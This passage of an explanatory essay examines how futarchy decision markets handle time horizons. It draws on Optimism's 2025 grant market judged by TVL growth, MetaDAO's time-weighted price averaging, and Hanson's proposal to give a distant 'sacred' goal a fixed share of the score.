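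A long lag also slows improvements to the system. A government that started in 2026 with a fifteen-year measure would wait until 2041 for its first complete result, by which time an organisation with twelve-week rounds could have finished about 65 of them. Hanson's *Futarchy Futurism* recommends starting with many similar decisions whose outcomes appear quickly, such as whom to hire or whether a project will meet its deadline. Such trials can show whether people understand the rules and whether the prices are easy to manipulate, but not whether traders will take account of harm that arrives in year fifteen.

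Timing also affects prices when traders expect a rejected policy to come back soon. Policy B is worth 8 points over ten years. If everyone expects the government to adopt it next month anyway, rejecting it today loses only a month of benefits, or about 0.08 points. The two prices will then be almost equal, and the policy may fail because everyone expects it to pass. Hanson's solution is to vote first, through the market, on a promise not to reconsider the policy for a long time. The prices should then reflect the full difference.

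### Twelve weeks at Optimism

Optimism runs a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, and gives grants to projects that use it and a family of related blockchains called the Superchain. In 2025 it let a decision market choose five projects to receive 100,000 of its OP tokens each. A committee called the Grants Council also chose five from the same 22 candidates.

The welfare measure was growth in total value locked (TVL), the dollar value of the assets people have deposited with a project. Optimism planned three weeks of trading, in which forecasters would bet play money on whether a project's growth would be higher or lower than the current estimate. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades, not counting 4,122 suspected bots that were removed.

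The evaluation window ran for 84 days, from 20 March to 12 June. Optimism chose that length because the launch was late and the measurement had to finish before the end of a governance season, not because grants take twelve weeks to work. If trading began at about the same time as the window, the grants can have affected only the window's last nine weeks.

The market's five choices and their predicted growth were Rocket Pool ($59 million), SuperForm ($48 million), Balancer & Beets ($47 million), Avantis ($44 million) and Polynomial ($41.2 million), for a total of about $239 million. A commenter on the findings put the actual growth at around $31 million, about an eighth of the forecast. That is consistent with Optimism's statement that the predictions were about $200 million too high.

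The market still did better than the council at choosing projects that grew. Both picked Rocket Pool and SuperForm, so they differed on only three projects each. The market's group grew by about $32.5 million more, mainly because of Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The market picked the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst. With so few projects, one different choice could have reversed the result.

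Optimism suggests several reasons for the inflated forecasts. Play money gave forecasters nothing to lose, the market's starting balance may have anchored their predictions, and some people may have traded to win grants for their favourites. The prizes may also have contributed, because contests that reward only the top few encourage bold predictions. Only the top 30 forecasters shared the 10,000 OP on offer, according to Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards*.

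The measure had two weaknesses. Rocket Pool's TVL stayed at zero under the official definition, apparently because people confused deposits of its token with deposits in the project. TVL in dollars also rises with the price of the assets. A project that holds 10,000 units of a cryptocurrency gains $5 million in TVL if the price rises from $2,000 to $2,500, even if nobody makes a new deposit. A longer window would give both grants and prices more time to affect TVL. Counting the units deposited instead of their dollar value would avoid the effect of prices.

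Optimism compared average TVL over the seven days before each date, which reduces the effect of last-minute manipulation, as Polymarket's averaging did. But someone could still deposit money for the final week and withdraw it on 13 June, after measurement had ended.

As with the job-training agencies, the score didn't separate growth caused by the grant from growth that would have happened anyway. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* quotes the question put to forecasters, which was how much each project's TVL would increase if it received the grant. They didn't have to forecast its TVL without the grant, although Hanson's design depends on comparing the two. A project that was about to grow for other reasons was therefore a good bet, even though it might have been a poor use of a grant.

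A reply on behalf of council members objected that the council was a poor comparison because it had seen little more than names on a spreadsheet. Optimism answered that it had advised the council to follow its usual process. The reply also recommended comparing the market with a random selection, which would show whether either group had any skill.

Optimism planned a second version with real money, more projects and a longer evaluation period, but that version now looks unlikely. Optimism's foundation decided "to conclude community-led grant experiments", according to its guide to a later season, quoted in a 2026 post on Goverland, a site about the governance of such organisations.

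### Averaging the prices that make the decision

MetaDAO, an organisation on the Solana blockchain, uses real-money decision markets to govern itself and supplies them to other organisations. The measure of welfare is the price of the organisation's own token. Traders price the token in two markets, one for if a proposal passes and one for if it fails. According to Delphi Digital's *Markets Will Save the World*, trading normally lasts three days, and a proposal passes if the average price in the "pass" market is at least 3% higher than in the "fail" market. Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?* describes markets that ran for five days. Each organisation can set its own trading period and threshold, according to Alea Research.

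The average is time-weighted, so a price counts in proportion to how long it lasts. Suppose both markets stand at $100 and someone wants to force a proposal through. If only the final price counted, pushing the pass price to $103 for a moment would be enough. With a three-day average, the manipulator has to hold it at $103 for all 72 hours, at $109 for one day, or at $316 for one hour. Meanwhile, other traders can sell to the manipulator at the inflated price.

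Averaging also makes the decision slower to respond to news. If the pass price is $106 for two days and then falls to $100 on bad news, the three-day average is still $104. The proposal passes even though traders no longer see any benefit in it. Hanson instead suggests a statistical test that would approve the proposal only if the price difference at the end of the period is unlikely to be random noise.

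These three days have nothing to do with how far ahead traders look. The trading period and the date of measurement are separate choices, as the following designs show:

| Design | Trading that decides | When someone measures the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's central bank | One week | Over the next ten years |
| Hanson's national government | Two consecutive weeks, in one illustration | Over the indefinite future |
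| Optimism | Three weeks | At the end of an 84-day window |
| MetaDAO | Usually three days | No fixed date |

An early description by the Ethereum Foundation (2014) also separates the price average that decides the policy from the later measurement that decides the payout. The policy with the higher average price wins, and holders of its contracts are paid "after some time", according to the success metric. Doubling the averaging period makes it harder to change the decision by buying contracts, but policy A would still beat policy B if the contracts paid on two years of welfare. Polymarket's change in August 2026 averaged the Bitcoin price that determined which bets paid out, rather than the prices of the bets.

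MetaDAO has no separate measurement because its traders end up with ordinary tokens, which they can sell whenever they like. Hanson has long argued that such prices can reflect expectations about the distant future. In a 2000 mailing-list exchange with McCluskey, *Re: Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs*, he wrote that stock markets "implicitly forecast out to infinity" because a share's value depends on all future profits. McCluskey replied that few investors try to forecast more than five years ahead on most questions they consider important.

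A token price can reflect harm in year ten, but only if buyers expect that harm. A trader who plans to sell on the fourth day gains from anything that impresses the next buyer, as does an executive whose shares all vest at once. Using the market price also gives the organisation feedback sooner, because it sees the price every day, but the price doesn't show whether investors' long-term expectations were right.

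### Goals decades or centuries away

At a discount rate of 3%, an event a hundred years away has about a twentieth of the weight it would have today, and one two hundred years away has almost none. Hanson has recently proposed avoiding this by giving a distant goal a fixed share of the score. *Culture-Guiding Futarchy* suggests that a large government could put perhaps 30% of the weight on a "sacred" goal, such as the date when a million people live in space, and the rest on ordinary aims such as peace, income and leisure.

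Hanson wants to prevent the collapse of civilisation, which would make such a goal impossible. The goal should also be one that people would willingly make sacrifices for. People could use test markets to compare different goals and weights and see which gave the best chance of avoiding collapse with the least harm to everything else. These markets would also need some way to pay people before anyone knew whether civilisation had survived.

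A date of this kind is harder to fake than a yearly statistic because a million people would actually have to live in space, but it is still a proxy. A government could reach it sooner by packing people into orbiting dormitories while life on Earth got worse, and the 70% on ordinary aims would limit this only if traders expected the damage to show up there. Most traders would also have to sell long before the date arrived, so for decades their profits would depend on other people's forecasts.

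Hanson admits that even the best experts have little idea how policy could change a culture, and proposes practising on companies first. Employees, customers and investors would trade in linked markets on a company's policies, measures of its culture and its future share price. Someone who understood how a policy affects staff turnover could bet on that link without forecasting the share price. Companies often run cultural programmes, and Hanson estimates that two-thirds of them fail. These programmes often last about five years, so traders would find out within a few years whether they had been right.
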